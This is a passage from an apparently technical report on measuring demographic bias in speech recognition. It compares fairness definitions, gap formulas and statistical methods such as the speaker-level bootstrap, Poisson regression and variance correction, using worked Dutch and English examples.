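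PER suits pronunciation if annotators transcribed the sounds that speakers actually made. Feng and colleagues instead used a dictionary to convert word transcripts into sounds. If a transcriber had changed *pasketti* to *spaghetti*, the reference would contain the sounds of *spaghetti* rather than those the child made. Phonetic transcripts need normalizing too. Lavechin and colleagues reduced 967 symbols from different collections to 57 sounds and ignored vowel length, so their PER doesn't count errors in vowel length.

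To measure lost meaning, Wagner and colleagues propose the content loss rate, the share of words in the corrected reference that are missing from the output. Whisper's content loss on the TED talks was 3.8% whichever reference they used for WER. They subtract content loss from WER and attribute the remainder, about 60% of Whisper's WER on the meetings, to transcription style. But this method also counts hallucinated words as style. Content loss would miss many of Whisper's errors on the Indian-accented English that Ginjala and colleagues tested, because about half of them were insertions.

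Other meaning-based measures use a language model to score how similar two texts are. They can avoid penalizing a harmless change such as *doggy* to *dog*, but they may also give too small a penalty for changing *fifteen* to *fifty*, which would be a serious error in a prescription.

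## Choosing a bias measure

Once an auditor has a word error rate (WER) for each group, they can use a bias measure to calculate the gap between groups. Researchers use many formulas for this, and whether a system appears to have become fairer can depend on the formula. Before choosing one, an auditor has to decide what kind of equality to check for.

### What equality could mean

The most common standard, equal error, requires every group to have the same average WER. Two groups can meet this standard even if the system works much less consistently for one of them. Suppose every adult in a test has a WER of 20%, while four-fifths of the children have 5% and the rest have 80%. Both groups average 20%, but a fifth of the children get useless transcripts.

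Another standard is an equal chance of adequate service, which means that the same share of each group has a WER below some limit. With a limit of 30%, all the adults and 80% of the children in the example get adequate service. With a limit of 10%, none of the adults do, but 80% of the children still do. Since the choice of limit can change which group looks disadvantaged, an auditor should base it on what the software is for and report results for several limits.

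A stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, requires the output to stay the same if only the speaker's voice changed. Researchers can't test this directly because, as Lin and colleagues explain, no current method can change a speaker's group in a recording without changing anything else. Instead, they can use software to make a recording sound like someone from another group saying the same words, then compare the two transcripts. If the transcripts differ, the cause may be the new voice or artifacts of the conversion. If they match, the recognizer may still fail on real children, because raising an adult's pitch doesn't reproduce a five-year-old's pronunciation.

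*Lost in Transcription* (2024) applies the counterfactual idea to disfluencies, such as repeated words. The output should stay the same only if the reference transcript is corrected, since a verbatim transcript should change when the speaker repeats a word.

### Rules made for yes-or-no decisions

Most formal definitions of fairness come from work on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to get a yes. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same rate of wrong refusals among people who should get a yes, and the same rate of wrong approvals among people who should get a no.

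Unlike a yes-or-no decision, a transcript can be slightly or badly wrong, and the correct output depends on what the person said. Requiring the same mix of outputs for every group would penalize accurate transcripts when groups, such as children and older adults, talk about different things.

Lin and colleagues suggest setting a limit on WER, so that each transcript either passes or fails. The correct outcome for every speaker is a pass, so demographic parity and equalized odds both require an equal share of passing transcripts in each group. This may be why researchers classify the usual measures differently. Herron and colleagues treat them as a form of statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, while Lin and colleagues link gaps in error rates mainly to equalized odds.

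Equalized odds and demographic parity again give different results when software uses the transcript to make a decision. Suppose native children misread 5% of words and non-native children 15%. For both groups, a reading tutor catches 80% of the misreadings and wrongly flags 2% of the correct words. The tutor satisfies equalized odds, but it flags 5.9% of the native children's words and 13.7% of the non-native children's, so it fails demographic parity. Equalized odds is the better rule for this tutor, because making those shares equal would mean missing more of the non-native children's mistakes or wrongly flagging more of the native children's correct words.

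Lin and colleagues list seven definitions of fairness for speech technology. The table applies them to a speech recognizer.

| Definition | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | The system doesn't use labels such as age or first language | The voice itself reveals much of this information |
| Demographic parity | The same share of each group gets a certain outcome | Some outcomes should differ between groups |
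| Equalized odds | Error rates are equal among cases with the same correct answer | Mistakes in the reference transcripts distort the result |
| Counterfactual fairness | The output stays the same if only the speaker's group changes | No method can change the group alone |
| Robustness | Gaps stay small when every group's recordings get the same added noise | The result depends on the noise the auditor chooses |
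| Equal associations | Outputs don't differ between groups in traits such as toxicity | It matters mostly for systems that answer or generate speech |
| Validity | The target is the right thing to measure, and people can challenge it | No formula can settle this |

Unawareness offers almost no protection here. A recognizer that never receives a speaker's age can still make three times as many errors on children.

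### When equal error is still unfair

Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that equal accuracy is not enough for fair treatment. Two people may both order a pizza by voice, but one needs 30 seconds while the other spends three minutes repeating and clarifying. A measure of the final result would score them equally. Choi and Choi call the extra time "temporal taxation". They also argue that persistent failure on certain ways of speaking is disrespectful, because it signals that some voices matter less.

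Their figures for lost time are illustrations rather than measurements. Assuming each error takes 10 to 15 seconds to correct, they estimate that someone who uses voice software 20 times a day could lose 30 to 45 minutes daily, or more than 180 hours a year. The yearly total holds only near the top of the daily range, since losing 30 minutes on each of 250 working days comes to 125 hours.

The objection is a good reason to add other measures, but not to stop measuring errors. Choi and Choi themselves call accuracy measures essential, and the repetition they describe starts with a recognition error. An auditor can also record how long each group takes to finish a task and how often people repeat themselves. For example, children might take longer than adults to notice and correct the same mistake, so they could lose more time even if both groups had the same WER.

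Some people stop using speech recognition. Liang and Wassink cite a study in which about 76% of people who found the effort and concerns excessive would never return to voice assistants. A company that tests only recordings from current users would miss these people and could understate the performance gap between groups.

### Formulas for the size of a gap

Lin and colleagues sort fairness measures for speech into six families by their mathematics. Audits of speech recognition mostly use the family that compares error rates between groups. Of the other families, one tests the yes-or-no rules, another compares a system's outputs when the voice is changed, and a third detects stereotypes in what a system generates.

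A fifth family compares how well confidence scores match accuracy in each group. Suppose a recognizer's transcripts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time for adults but only 70% for children. An app that asks users to repeat themselves only when confidence is low would then act on more misrecognized commands from children. The remaining family measures how well a speaker's group can be predicted from a network's internal representation of the audio. This can help explain a gap, but a network can encode a speaker's group without performing worse for that group.

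The table gives the main formulas for comparing error rates. E is one group's WER, B is the WER of the best-served group, W is that of the worst-served group, and A is that of the norm group, usually adult native speakers. M is the average of the groups' WERs, and G is the number of groups.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Difference from the best group | E − B |
| Relative difference from the best group | (E − B) / B |
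| Difference from the norm group | E − A |
| Relative difference from the norm group | (E − A) / A |
| Overall bias | The average of any one of the four measures above across groups |
| Max-min gap | W − B |
| Max-min ratio | W / B |
| Standard deviation | √(sum of (E − M)² / (G − 1)) |
| Gini coefficient | Sum of the absolute differences between all ordered pairs of groups / (2 × G² × M) |

The standard deviation measures how far the groups' WERs typically lie from their average. Some researchers divide by G instead of G − 1, which makes the standard deviation about 11% smaller with five groups. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is half the average difference in WER between two randomly drawn groups, divided by the average WER. It is 0 when all groups have the same WER.

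If a system improves evenly, for example by halving every group's WER, the differences in percentage points, the max-min gap and the standard deviation halve too, but the relative differences, the ratio and the Gini coefficient stay the same.

Relative measures can also change sharply when the norm group has very few errors. Suppose WER falls from 2% to 1% for adults, the norm group, and from 20% to 18% for children. The difference shrinks from 18 percentage points to 17, but the relative difference rises from 9 to 17. The system now makes two fewer errors per 100 words for children, but their error rate is 18 times that of adults, up from 10 times.

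A small difference in percentage points can look substantial as a ratio. *Everyone deserves their voice to be heard* (Raes, Lensink and Pechenizkiy, 2024) tested Whisper on Dutch recordings from Common Voice. The large model had a WER of 7.4% for men and 6.7% for women, a gap of 0.7 points and a ratio of 1.10. The ratio was within the 25% tolerance the team had chosen after talks with the Dutch public broadcaster, although the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

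Herron and colleagues use another reference point, the average over the whole test set. This average, like the error rate of any broad group, depends on the mix of speakers. If adults have a WER of 10% and children 30%, the children's WER is 114% above the average when a fifth of the speakers are children, but 50% above it when half are.

### Averaging within a group

A group's WER depends on how the auditor averages it. Suppose one child says 900 words with a WER of 10%, and another says 100 words with a WER of 50%. Pooling their words gives 14%, while averaging the two children's WERs gives 30%. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging by speaker, so that talkative people don't dominate the result.

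But they weight all of a speaker's clips equally, so a one-word clip with six hallucinated words counts as much as a long, accurate one. Raes and colleagues avoid this by weighting each clip by its word count before comparing speakers. Pooling the words within each speaker and then averaging across speakers combines the two approaches and solves both problems.

Herron and colleagues also remove speakers whose WER is extremely high or low relative to the rest, so that one unusual speaker doesn't distort a small group's results. An auditor who does this should report the results before and after removing speakers, as with filtering clips by WER.

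All these formulas can use another error measure in place of WER. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) found that two meaning-based measures exposed gaps that WER did not.

### A worked example

*How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), by Tanvina Patel and colleagues, compares several of these measures on Dutch systems. The team trained a recognizer on about 430 hours of adult native speech from CGN, then trained it again with augmentation, which adds altered versions of the recordings to the training data. They tested both versions on the five JASMIN groups and used native adults from CGN as the norm group. The table gives the WERs on read speech.

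| Speakers | Without augmentation | With augmentation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native children | 41.6% | 35.0% | −6.6 |
| Native teenagers | 21.5% | 18.4% | −3.1 |
| Non-native teenagers | 52.2% | 49.6% | −2.6 |
| Non-native adults | 57.2% | 57.5% | +0.3 |
| Native older adults | 27.7% | 25.7% | −2.0 |
| Norm group | 9.5% | 6.9% | −2.6 |

Native teenagers have the lowest WER of the JASMIN groups, so they are the reference for the measures based on the best group. Without augmentation, the other four groups' WERs are 20.1, 30.7, 35.7 and 6.2 points higher than the teenagers', an average gap of 23.18 points. The next table gives the results for all the measures and includes the norm group only where it is the reference.

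| Measure | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Average WER | 40.0% | 37.2% |
| Overall bias against the best group | 23.18 points | 23.55 points |
| Overall bias against the best group, relative | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| Overall bias against the norm group | 30.54 points | 30.34 points |
| Overall bias against the norm group, relative | 3.21 | 4.40 |
| Max-min gap | 35.7 points | 39.1 points |
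| Max-min ratio | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Standard deviation | 15.3 points | 16.3 points |
| Gini coefficient | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Augmentation lowered the average WER, but seven of the eight bias measures rose. The exception, the difference from the norm group, fell by only 0.2 points, because the norm group's WER fell by 2.6 points and the other groups' average by 2.8. As a proportion of the norm group's WER, the same difference rose by more than a third, because augmentation removed 27% of the norm group's errors but only 7% of the other groups'.

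The gaps moved in opposite directions for different groups, which none of the overall numbers shows. Compared with native teenagers, the gap for native children narrowed from 20.1 points to 16.6, while the gap for non-native adults widened from 35.7 to 39.1. A developer of a children's reading app would therefore have good reason to use augmentation, but a developer of a Dutch course for adults would gain nothing from it.

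Overall bias also depends on the number of groups used as the divisor. The paper's formula divides by the total number of groups, which would be five, but its printed results against the best group divide by four because they leave that group out. Including it, with a difference of zero, would give 18.54 and 18.84 points instead of 23.18 and 23.55. Bias rises slightly either way, but comparing these figures with another study's requires knowing which divisor each study used. Overall measures also tend to be too high when groups are small.

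### When the norm group does badly

A high error rate in the norm group can make a poor system look fair. Patel and colleagues also tested the small version of Whisper, before and after extra training on CGN. In the table, the JASMIN speakers talk to a machine, while the norm group's recordings are telephone conversations.

| Speakers | Trained on CGN, no augmentation | Whisper small | Whisper small with extra training |
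|---|---|---|---|
| Native children | 48.7% | 54.5% | 43.5% |
| Native teenagers | 38.6% | 40.6% | 37.6% |
| Non-native teenagers | 58.2% | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Non-native adults | 59.4% | 73.1% | 58.3% |
| Native older adults | 40.9% | 50.9% | 43.9% |
| Norm group | 23.7% | 54.1% | 22.7% |
| Overall bias against the norm group | 25.46 points | 1.58 points | 25.88 points |
| Overall bias against the best group | 13.20 points | 18.85 points | 13.73 points |

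An auditor who compared the three systems only by their bias against the norm group would choose the worst one, Whisper without extra training. Its bias was only 1.58 points, but its WER was higher than that of the system trained on CGN for all six groups. Extra training reduced Whisper's WER by 3 to 15 points for four of the five JASMIN groups and barely changed it for non-native teenagers, yet overall bias rose to 25.88 points.

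The main cause is the norm group's WER of 54.1%. The average also hides some of the variation because negative and positive gaps partly cancel out. Native teenagers' WER was 13.5 points below the norm group's, while non-native adults' was 19.0 points above it. Whisper tends to omit hesitations, which may also have raised its WER on the telephone calls, and some of the improvement after extra training could come from learning CGN's transcription style.

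Using the best group as the reference avoids this problem, and Whisper without extra training then has the most bias of the three systems. Patel and colleagues write that Whisper has the lowest overall bias on all measures, but their table contradicts this. Whisper's bias on human-machine speech, measured relative to the best group, is 18.85 points, the highest of the five systems they tested.

Their table also almost certainly contains a misprint. For Whisper with extra training on read speech, it lists an overall bias of 24.9 points relative to the norm group. The five groups' WERs average 42.0% and the norm group's is 7.8%, so the bias should be 34.2 points. Bias before the extra training was 25.26 points, so the printed number makes the training appear to have reduced bias slightly, when it actually increased it by about nine points. The paper's relative bias figure, 4.38, matches 34.2,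 and its text correctly describes an increase.

### When a smaller gap is worse

Even with the best group as the reference, measured bias can rise when every group improves. On human-machine speech, augmentation lowered the WER of all five JASMIN groups and the norm group by between 3.7 and 12.2 points. Overall bias relative to the best group still rose from 13.20 points to 18.73, because native teenagers improved the most. A developer whose only goal was to minimize this measure would have to reject the augmentation.

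Many methods for making software fairer shrink the gap between groups partly by making results worse for the better-served group, even when this helps no one else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. For example, a speech recognizer could equalize WER between adults and children by transcribing adults less accurately. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that developers should instead set a minimum acceptable level of performance for every group and improve results for the groups that fall below it.

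A score that combines average error with the gap between groups doesn't necessarily prevent levelling down. *Normal-Anchored First-Order Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning based Whisper Fine-Tuning* (2026), on recognizing the speech of people with a cleft lip or palate, scores each system as the negative of a weighted sum of its average WER and the difference in WER between two groups. With both weights set to 1, a system with WERs of 10% and 30% scores −40, while one with WERs of 28% and 30% scores −31. The second system scores higher even though neither group is better off with it.

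The weights are also hard to justify. *Integrating Base Performance and Performance Differences in Automatic Speech Recognition Metrics*, a student project by van Vliet at Delft, combined each group's own error with its gap and applied the new measures to the systems from Patel's study. They showed much the same pattern as the existing measures, with the most bias against non-native speakers, but the project did not settle how to choose the weights. Reporting the error rates and the gap separately removes the need for weights.

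### Testing the recommendations

Patel and colleagues' most useful suggestion is to break error rates down by speaker group and type of speech. Only this breakdown shows that augmentation improved recognition of native children's read speech but had no effect on recognition of non-native adults' read speech.

They also recommend reporting the median and standard deviation, because an average can hide differences and is sensitive to extreme values. The median works less well when there are only a few groups. On read speech, it fell from 41.6% to 35.0% with augmentation, but both figures are the native children's WER, the middle one of five. The median would have been the same even if the non-native adults' WER had risen to 90%.

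The median WER across a group's speakers describes a typical speaker, but it can hide a minority with much higher error rates. In the earlier example, a fifth of the children had a WER of 80%, but the children's median would be 5%. Patel and colleagues found that the median was mostly lower than the average within their groups, which suggests that some recordings had far more errors than the rest. An auditor should therefore report the median and the average, along with the share of speakers whose WER exceeds a high threshold.

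The standard deviation did reflect the widening on read speech, rising from 15.3 to 16.3 points. But it also rose on human-machine speech, from 9.6 to 11.2 points, even though every group improved. It measures how spread out the groups are, but not which groups improved or whether any got worse.

To measure bias, Patel and colleagues recommend a relative measure that includes the norm group and uses the group with the lowest WER as the reference. On read speech, that is the norm group, so the result matches the relative measure against the norm group, which rose from 3.21 to 4.40. On human-machine speech, the recommended measure partly corrects the distortion caused by the norm group's high WER. Whisper's relative bias becomes about 0.4 instead of 0.03 because native teenagers are now the reference. But the system trained on CGN scores about 1.1, so Whisper still looks fairer even though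 it performs worse for every group.

Another drawback is that the best group can change from one system to another. Whisper's best group is teenagers talking to a machine, while the CGN-trained system's is adults on the telephone, so the two systems' figures use different baselines. A fixed reference group is better for comparing systems, provided that it did the same task as the other groups and that the auditor reports that group's WER.

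Patel and colleagues advise against using the norm group when the training data is unavailable, as with many pre-trained models. However, an auditor can compare children with native adults without the training data, and needs it only to establish that the system was built mainly on native adults' speech.

Finally, they recommend collecting users' experiences, because bias has no known correct value to check a formula against. Collecting them also answers part of Choi and Choi's objection.

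### Matching the measure to the question

Raes and colleagues advise researchers to identify the harm before choosing a measure. They study automatic subtitles, where errors can misrepresent the speaker and deprive deaf viewers of information. Both harms depend on how many words are wrong, so a difference in percentage points fits better than a ratio. Error rates of 1% and 2% have the same ratio as 20% and 40%, but the first gap probably bothers few viewers, while the second could make the subtitles useless.

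| Question | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How many more errors do children get per 100 words? | Difference from a fixed reference group | The reference group's WER and task |
| How many times as many errors do they get? | Max-min ratio or relative difference | Both WERs, especially if one is very low |
| How far apart are the best- and worst-served groups? | Max-min gap | Which groups they are |
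| How uneven is the system across many groups? | Standard deviation, or Gini coefficient for relative unevenness | Average WER and each group's WER |
| How many people can use the system? | Share of speakers below a WER limit | Results for several limits |
| Does the voice alone change the transcript? | Changed-voice test | A check for conversion artefacts |
| Did an update help non-native adults? | Their own WER before and after | The change in their gap |

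The max-min gap needs particular care when comparing studies with different numbers of groups. Splitting non-native adults by first language can widen the gap but never narrow it, because at least one new group will have a WER at or above the original group's average, and at least one will have a WER at or below it. A study with twenty groups will therefore tend to find a larger gap than one with five, even with the same recognizer.

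An auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results. With the read-speech data, a company could truthfully report that augmentation reduced bias relative to the norm group, while a critic using a different measure could truthfully report that it increased bias by more than a third. Publishing the WER and number of speakers for every group, including the norm group, guards against such selective reporting. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer and catch misprints such as the 24.9. They can't recover the group results from an overall score.

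## Separating real gaps from sampling noise

If an auditor repeated a study with different speakers from the same groups, the word error rates (WERs) would differ slightly, and so would any bias measure calculated from them. Some of a measured gap may therefore be due to which speakers happened to take part. This chance error usually depends much more on the number of speakers than on the number of words.

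### Why thousands of words can be a small sample

Suppose 20 children say 300 words each and a recognizer has a WER of 30%. If errors on the 6,000 words were independent, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 6,000), or 0.6 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the auditor would report a WER of 30%, plus or minus 1.2 points.

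But one child's words are not independent. If a recognizer misses a word because the child slurs it, it will probably miss more of that child's words. The within-speaker correlation measures this. It is 0 if errors cluster no more within speakers than between them, and 1 if the recognizer gets either all or none of a speaker's words right. The effective number of words is:

total words / (1 + (words per speaker − 1) × correlation)

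With an assumed correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is 6,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.05), or about 376 words. The margin of error grows from 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points.

| Speakers | Words from each | Total words | Effective words | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 376 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 3,000 | 60,000 | 397 | 4.5 points |
| 200 | 300 | 60,000 | 3,762 | 1.5 points |

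Recording ten times as many children cuts the margin of error by two thirds, but collecting that much more speech from the same children barely reduces it.

At this WER, a correlation of 0.05 means that individual children's error rates typically differ from the average by about 10 points. If the spread were 15 points, as Herron and colleagues assume, the correlation would be about 0.11 and the margin 6.7 points.

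Treating errors as a proportion is a simplification, because inserted words can push WER above 100%. The formula is useful for planning, but once the auditor has results, they should estimate the margin from the differences between speakers.

Herron and colleagues suspect that Feng's group based its claims of statistical significance on the number of recordings rather than the number of speakers. This choice hardly matters for the main Dutch gaps. If speakers' WERs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points for the 38.5-point gap between 63 native teenagers and 45 non-native adults, and about 5 points for the 17-point gap between native children and teenagers. But the margin is at least 19 points for the 5-point difference between four women at level A1 and six at B1.

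### Resampling speakers

An auditor can estimate the margin without a formula by using the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the existing one. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, adapted it to speech by drawing whole blocks of related recordings, such as all those from one speaker. For a gap between children and adults, it works like this:

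1. List each speaker's errors and reference words.
2. From a group of 20 children, draw 20 at random, returning each child to the pool before the next draw. Some children will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Add up the errors and words of the children drawn, counting a child drawn twice both times, and calculate the WER.
4. Do the same for the adults and subtract one WER from the other.
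5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times, then discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the gaps. The rest span a 95% interval.

If the interval excludes zero, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. To compare two recognizers on the same people, the auditor uses the same draw of speakers for both.

Drawing individual recordings instead of speakers makes the interval too narrow. Liu and Peng simulated two systems with WERs of 10.0% and 9.5% on 3,000 recordings, grouped into blocks of 30 with correlated errors. A 95% interval should contain the true difference in 95% of simulations. When the correlation between recordings in a block was 0.05, intervals made by drawing individual recordings contained it in only 78.1% of simulations, compared with 95.2% for intervals made by drawing whole blocks. When the correlation was 0.4, the figures were 41.2% and 95.9%.

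The effect can be large on real speech too. In *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, Liu and Peng (2022) tested a system on the harder part of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. The system's WER was 10.1% on 2,939 recordings from 33 speakers. Resampling recordings gave an interval from 9.7% to 10.5%, while resampling speakers gave one from 8.4% to 12.2%, more than four times as wide.

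They argue that resampling speakers can be too cautious, because errors on two very different sentences may be unrelated even if the same person reads both. They instead group each speaker's recordings by text similarity, which narrowed the interval to 8.8% to 11.7%. For an audit of children or non-native speakers, resampling whole speakers is safer, since a child's voice or a learner's accent affects every sentence.

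Ginjala and colleagues resampled recordings, so their intervals are probably too narrow. Some of their conclusions would still hold with wider intervals. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the intervals were 8.1% to 8.7% for Black speakers and 2.6% to 3.1% for White speakers, and they would not overlap even if both were four times as wide. For the smaller of IBM's two Granite models, the intervals were 12.7% to 14.3% and 8.4% to 11.5%, and they would overlap if both were twice as wide.

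Even these narrow intervals cast doubt on one of the study's most striking results, that Whisper large-v3 did worse on Indian-accented English than the much smaller Whisper model. The large model's WER was 19.0%, with an interval from 9.5% to 43.5%, which includes the small model's 17.6%. The lopsided interval suggests that one or a few runaway transcripts contained most of the inserted words. Resamples that left them out had a WER of around 10%.

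With very few speakers, even resampling speakers is unreliable, because every draw reuses the same people. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) tests ways of adapting recognizers to dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control, on collections of five and six speakers. For one recognizer, adapting only the network's upper layers worked better than adapting all layers when everyone's speech was pooled. The same was true for five of the six speakers individually, but for the sixth, who contributed little text, adapting all layers was 1.1 points better. When each speaker counted equally, the advantage of adapting only the upper layers was no longer reliable.

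The study also uses a test that assumes each speaker's difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign if the choice of layers had no effect. Six speakers allow only 64 combinations of signs, so even if all six differences have the same sign, the probability of that happening by chance is 2 in 64, or about 3%. With five speakers, the probability is about 6%, so the test can never reach the usual 5% threshold.

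### A regression for error counts

Resampling shows how uncertain a gap is, but doesn't adjust for other differences between the groups. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, use a regression that does both. For recording *j* from speaker *i*, the equation is:

log(λᵢⱼ) = log(Nᵢⱼ) + μᵢ + θ · xᵢⱼ + rᵢ

Here λ is the expected number of errors and N is the number of reference words. The group effect, μ, is the same for everyone in a group. The list x contains nuisance factors, such as background noise or gender, and θ contains their effects. The random effect r allows each speaker to have more or fewer errors than expected for their group. The model assumes these speaker effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the curve's width from the data.

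Actual error counts vary around λ according to a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. Liu and colleagues chose it over the binomial distribution, which describes proportions, because a recording can have more errors than words.

The equation uses logarithms, so a difference between two group effects becomes a ratio of error rates. If the children's effect minus the adults' is *d*, children have e^*d* times as many errors per word, with everything else in the model equal. For example, a difference of 0.405 means about 1.5 times as many errors, or 50% more.

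Liu and colleagues first simulated two groups with identical true error rates. In one experiment, a nuisance factor that raised errors by 11% affected 90% of recordings in one group and 10% in the other. Comparing the raw WERs produced a "significant" gap in 83.3% of simulations, while a regression that included the factor did so in 5.1%, about the 5% expected by chance. In another experiment, each group had 5,000 recordings from 100 speakers who differed substantially. Resampling recordings found a false gap in 42.6% of simulations, while the regression found one in 5.2%. The simulated errors followed the regression's own assumptions, so it may perform worse on real recordings.

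On LibriSpeech, comparing raw WERs led to opposite conclusions about gender. The table gives men's WER divided by women's, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| LibriSpeech test set | Speakers | Raw ratio | Ratio from the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner recordings | 40 | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) |
| Harder recordings | 33 | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) |

With the regression, neither set shows a reliable difference between men and women, because both intervals include 1. An auditor using only the raw ratios would conclude that the recognizer favours men on one set and women on the other. When the team also adjusted for sentence content, the ratios moved to 1.01 and 1.19. Differences in the text may therefore explain part of the original contrast, but the evidence is weak with so few speakers.

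The regression and the raw figures can also show gaps in opposite directions. Veliche and colleagues used the regression to analyze the results of one of Meta's own models on Fair-Speech. The raw WER was 4.66% for native speakers of English and 4.71% for people with another first language, but the regression estimated that the model made 18% fewer errors for the second group. The likely reason is that the regression compares typical speakers, whereas a few people with very high error rates can dominate a pooled WER, so both figures are worth reporting.

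Veliche and colleagues made 32 comparisons between pairs of groups. If no groups truly differed, one or two would still look significant at the 95% level. An auditor who makes many comparisons should use a stricter threshold or name the few that matter before seeing the results.

The Poisson distribution assumes that the variance in error counts equals the expected count, but hallucinations can make real counts vary much more. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* instead uses a Tweedie model, which allows the variance to grow faster than the mean. The link between error rates and the distance of a speaker's first language from English remained significant for every recognizer tested after adjusting for differences between collections.

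### Why overall bias measures come out too high

Chance can make the gap between two groups look too large or too small, but it tends to inflate measures of spread across many groups, such as the standard deviation or max-min gap of their WERs. If ten groups have the same true WER, their measured WERs will still differ, so both measures will be above zero.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward statistical bias in all six overall measures they examined, including the max-min gap and ratio. For the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, they derived its exact size. Let Y be a group's measured WER, μ its true WER, and σ its standard error. With K groups, the sum of squared deviations from the average is:

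Σ(Y − average Y)² = ΣY² − K × (average Y)²

Noise raises the expected value of each Y² from μ² to μ² + σ². It also raises the expected square of the average, but only by Σσ² / K², because errors in different groups partly cancel out. Substituting both gives:

expected sum = Σ(μ − average μ)² + Σσ² − Σσ² / K

The last two terms equal Σσ² × (K − 1) / K. Dividing everything by K − 1, as the variance formula does, gives:

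expected measured variance = true variance + average σ²

The correction subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance between groups. Suppose five groups have WERs of 20%, 24%, 28%, 22% and 26%, each with a standard error of 3 points. The average is 24%, the squared deviations add up to 40, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 10. Subtracting 3², or 9, leaves 1, so the estimated standard deviation between groups falls from 3.2 points to 1.

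The corrected figure is still uncertain. If all five groups had the same true WER, chance would produce a variance of 10 or more about 35% of the time, so these results are compatible with no true differences between the groups. The subtraction can also give a negative number, which Lum and colleagues replace with zero.

The correction hardly matters when gaps are large and groups are reasonably large. In Patel and colleagues' Dutch results without augmentation, the standard deviation across the JASMIN groups was 15.3 points on read speech. If speakers within each group have a spread of 15 points, the correction lowers the standard deviation across groups only to about 15.2.

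### Why ordinary resampling fails here

Resampling the speakers in each group does not give a valid interval around the corrected variance, because the measured WERs already contain noise and resampling adds more. In the example with five groups, the variance of the resampled WERs would average about 19, because resampling adds another 9 to the measured 10. Subtracting 9 would then leave 10, not the corrected variance of 1.

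Lum and colleagues' double correction subtracts both layers. For a yes-or-no outcome measured on *n* people in a group, the noise to subtract is:

2Y(1 − Y) / n − Y(1 − Y) / n²

Here Y is the group's rate in the resample. The first term is twice the usual squared standard error, and the second is a small adjustment that matters only in very small groups. By the same reasoning, an auditor can subtract roughly twice the squared standard error when using a group's average WER across speakers.

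The team tested the method on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulations in which a 95% interval contained the true variance.

| Simulated groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, no true differences | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, no true differences | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, true differences | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
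| Unequal sizes, true differences | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The uncorrected intervals never included zero when the groups were truly equal. An auditor relying on them would have found unfairness every time.

### A ratio across thirty first languages

The max-min ratio is especially vulnerable to noise because it uses only the two most extreme groups. Suppose a recognizer has a true WER of 10% for speakers of each of thirty first languages, and each measured WER has a standard error of 3 points. Testing five speakers per language would give that standard error if individual speakers' WERs had a standard deviation of about 7 points. On average, the highest of the thirty measured WERs will be about 16% and the lowest about 4%, a ratio of roughly 4 even though the true WERs are equal. With five languages, the ratio would be about 2.

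Real collections can have even fewer speakers per language. Ginjala and colleagues found first-language ratios of up to 15 on Fair-Speech, which has only 111 speakers whose first language is not English. These speakers made about 45 recordings each, and a language needed 50 recordings to qualify, so a language could qualify with just two speakers. Some of the differences may be real, but a ratio between the two extremes isn't enough to establish that.

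The variance correction doesn't carry over to a ratio, but an auditor can find out how large a ratio chance would produce by shuffling the first-language labels among the speakers, keeping each person's recordings together, and recalculating the ratio, repeating this at least 1,000 times. If the observed ratio is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, it is not evidence of a gap between languages.

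Picking out the worst-served group has the same weakness. When Herron and colleagues split Fair-Speech by every available characteristic, the subgroup with the highest WER for Whisper consisted of Native Hawaiian speakers, although Native Hawaiians as a whole had a much lower WER than Black speakers. Fair-Speech has only 22 speakers in its Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander category. Herron and colleagues warn that such fine-grained comparisons are more likely to produce false conclusions.

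### How many speakers to recruit

A study with too few speakers can miss a real gap. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found a large but not statistically significant difference between age groups in EdAcc, a collection of accented English speech. Such a result doesn't show that the recognizer works equally well for the groups.

The formula behind Herron and colleagues' estimate of the speakers needed in each group is:

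n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (spread between speakers)² / (gap to detect)²

The first *z* sets the risk of a false alarm, and the second sets the risk of missing a real gap. With the usual values of 1.96 and 0.84, an audit has a 5% chance of finding a gap when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the planned size.

| Spread between speakers | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points | To detect 15 points |
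|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 | 16 | 7 |
| 15 points | 141 | 35 | 16 |
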